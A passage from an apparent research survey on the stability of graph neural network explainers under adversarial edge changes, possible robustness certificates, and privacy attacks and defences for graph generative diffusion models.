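Suppose an explainer chooses the subgraph with the lowest loss, and two subgraphs have losses of 0.100 and 0.101. A change that adds 0.002 to the first loss makes the explainer switch to the second subgraph, which changes the explanation completely even though the evidence available to the model has hardly changed.

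This is a reasonable defence of explainers on molecules and citation networks. It applies less to GXAttack's artificial graphs, because the program that generates them is designed to avoid redundant explanations. Li, Pang and colleagues kept the original evidence in the graph, but some of their data may have several valid explanations. Li, Geisler and colleagues largely avoided this problem but did not protect the original evidence.

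The defence is much less helpful to someone looking for weak points. If either of two neighbours is enough to support a prediction, an explainer that alternates between their edges may give a valid explanation each time, but neither edge is a weak point on its own.

If an importance map changes while the prediction stays the same, either the weak points have moved or the map never showed them reliably. One could distinguish the two cases by deleting the top edges of the old and new maps in turn and measuring how much the margin falls. If the fall is equally large for both, there are several important groups of edges. If it is small for both, neither map identifies a weak point. Li, Pang and colleagues and Li, Geisler and colleagues compare explanations with each other or with a known pattern, but neither group runs this test.

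In *ATEX-CF*, deleting GNNExplainer's top edges had little effect on Cora, which suggests that the second case is common there. In that case, making the explanation more stable would not make it a better guide for an attacker.

### More stable explainers

Researchers have tried several ways to make explanations more stable. Li, Geisler and colleagues describe RCExplainer, which looks for boundaries that separate many graphs of one class from those of another. Its explanation of a single graph depends on those shared boundaries, so small details of the graph should affect the explanation less. The method works only for piecewise linear networks, which behave like a linear function within each region of possible inputs.

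V-InFoR is designed for graphs that contain noise or adversarial edges. Its inventors tested six existing explainers on graphs where they flipped 20% of the edges at random without changing the prediction, and on graphs where an attack changed the prediction by altering at most 10% of the edges. Li, Geisler and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the explainers were fragile. In the second test, however, the explanation should change because the prediction did.

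Li, Geisler and colleagues attacked PGExplainer partly because an earlier comparison had found its explanations about 35% less unstable than the average for other explainers. However, a ranking of explainers under random changes may not hold against an attacker. On MUTAG, random changes replaced more of the edges in PGExplainer's explanations than in GSAT's, but the best attack replaced more of those in GSAT's.

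A certificate would give stronger protection, by proving that no attack below a certain size can change the explanation by more than a stated amount. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) derived upper limits on the instability of three explainers, including plain gradients, but only for random changes. In 2024, Li, Pang and colleagues left provably robust explainers to future work. The certificates available to them covered a model's predicted label or confidence, which is a single value, whereas an explainer returns a score for every edge.

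It is easy to write down what a simple certificate would need. Let $g$ be the gap between the lowest score in the explanation and the highest score outside it, and suppose that one edge flip can change any score by at most $s$. Two edges can approach each other by at most $2s$ per flip, so the explanation keeps the same edges after $\xi$ flips if

$$2s\xi < g$$

This assumes that the attacker does not delete those edges and that no new edge enters with a high score. With a gap of 0.3 and a maximum effect of 0.02, the explanation would survive seven flips. It is hard to prove a useful value of $s$. GNNExplainer, for instance, runs an optimisation on each graph, and a small change at the start can lead to a different solution.

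Such a certificate would help an inspector by limiting how far an attacker could push an added edge down the list. But it would guarantee only stability. An explainer that always returned the target's own links in alphabetical order would be very stable, even though it would use no information about the model.

### Protecting private information

A defender can also use an importance ranking to find the least important edges, which can change without much harm. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to protect a model's training data. The models it studies learn to generate new graphs from noise rather than classify nodes. The new graphs resemble the training graphs, which could be molecules or social networks.

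The generated graphs can reveal private information about the training graphs. Wang and colleagues matched each generated graph with the other generated graph most similar to it and kept the edges the two shared, which recovered up to 36% of the original training graphs exactly. They also estimated general properties of the training data. For a collection of film-industry networks, their best estimate of the average number of links per node was within 0.005 of the true value. Another attack tests whether a particular graph was in the training data. It reached an AUC of 0.999 when the attacker had graphs from the same dataset and 0.895 when the graphs came from a different one.

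The defence alters either the training graphs or the generated ones. To keep them useful, it deletes only the least significant edges and adds only those that should have the least effect. It therefore needs a ranking that covers absent edges as well as existing ones, as a gradient map does.

Wang and colleagues report that this protected the data about as well as two existing defences and offered a better balance between privacy and usefulness. This is some evidence that low scores can identify changes that reduce usefulness only slightly, at least for generative models. The model-copying experiments described earlier tested the same idea on classifiers, with mixed results.

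The existing defences differ from the new one in more than how they choose edges, so the better balance could have other causes. Flipping the same number of randomly chosen edges would measure how much the ranking contributes. The number of flips also matters, because two interchangeable edges can each have a low score and still be important together.
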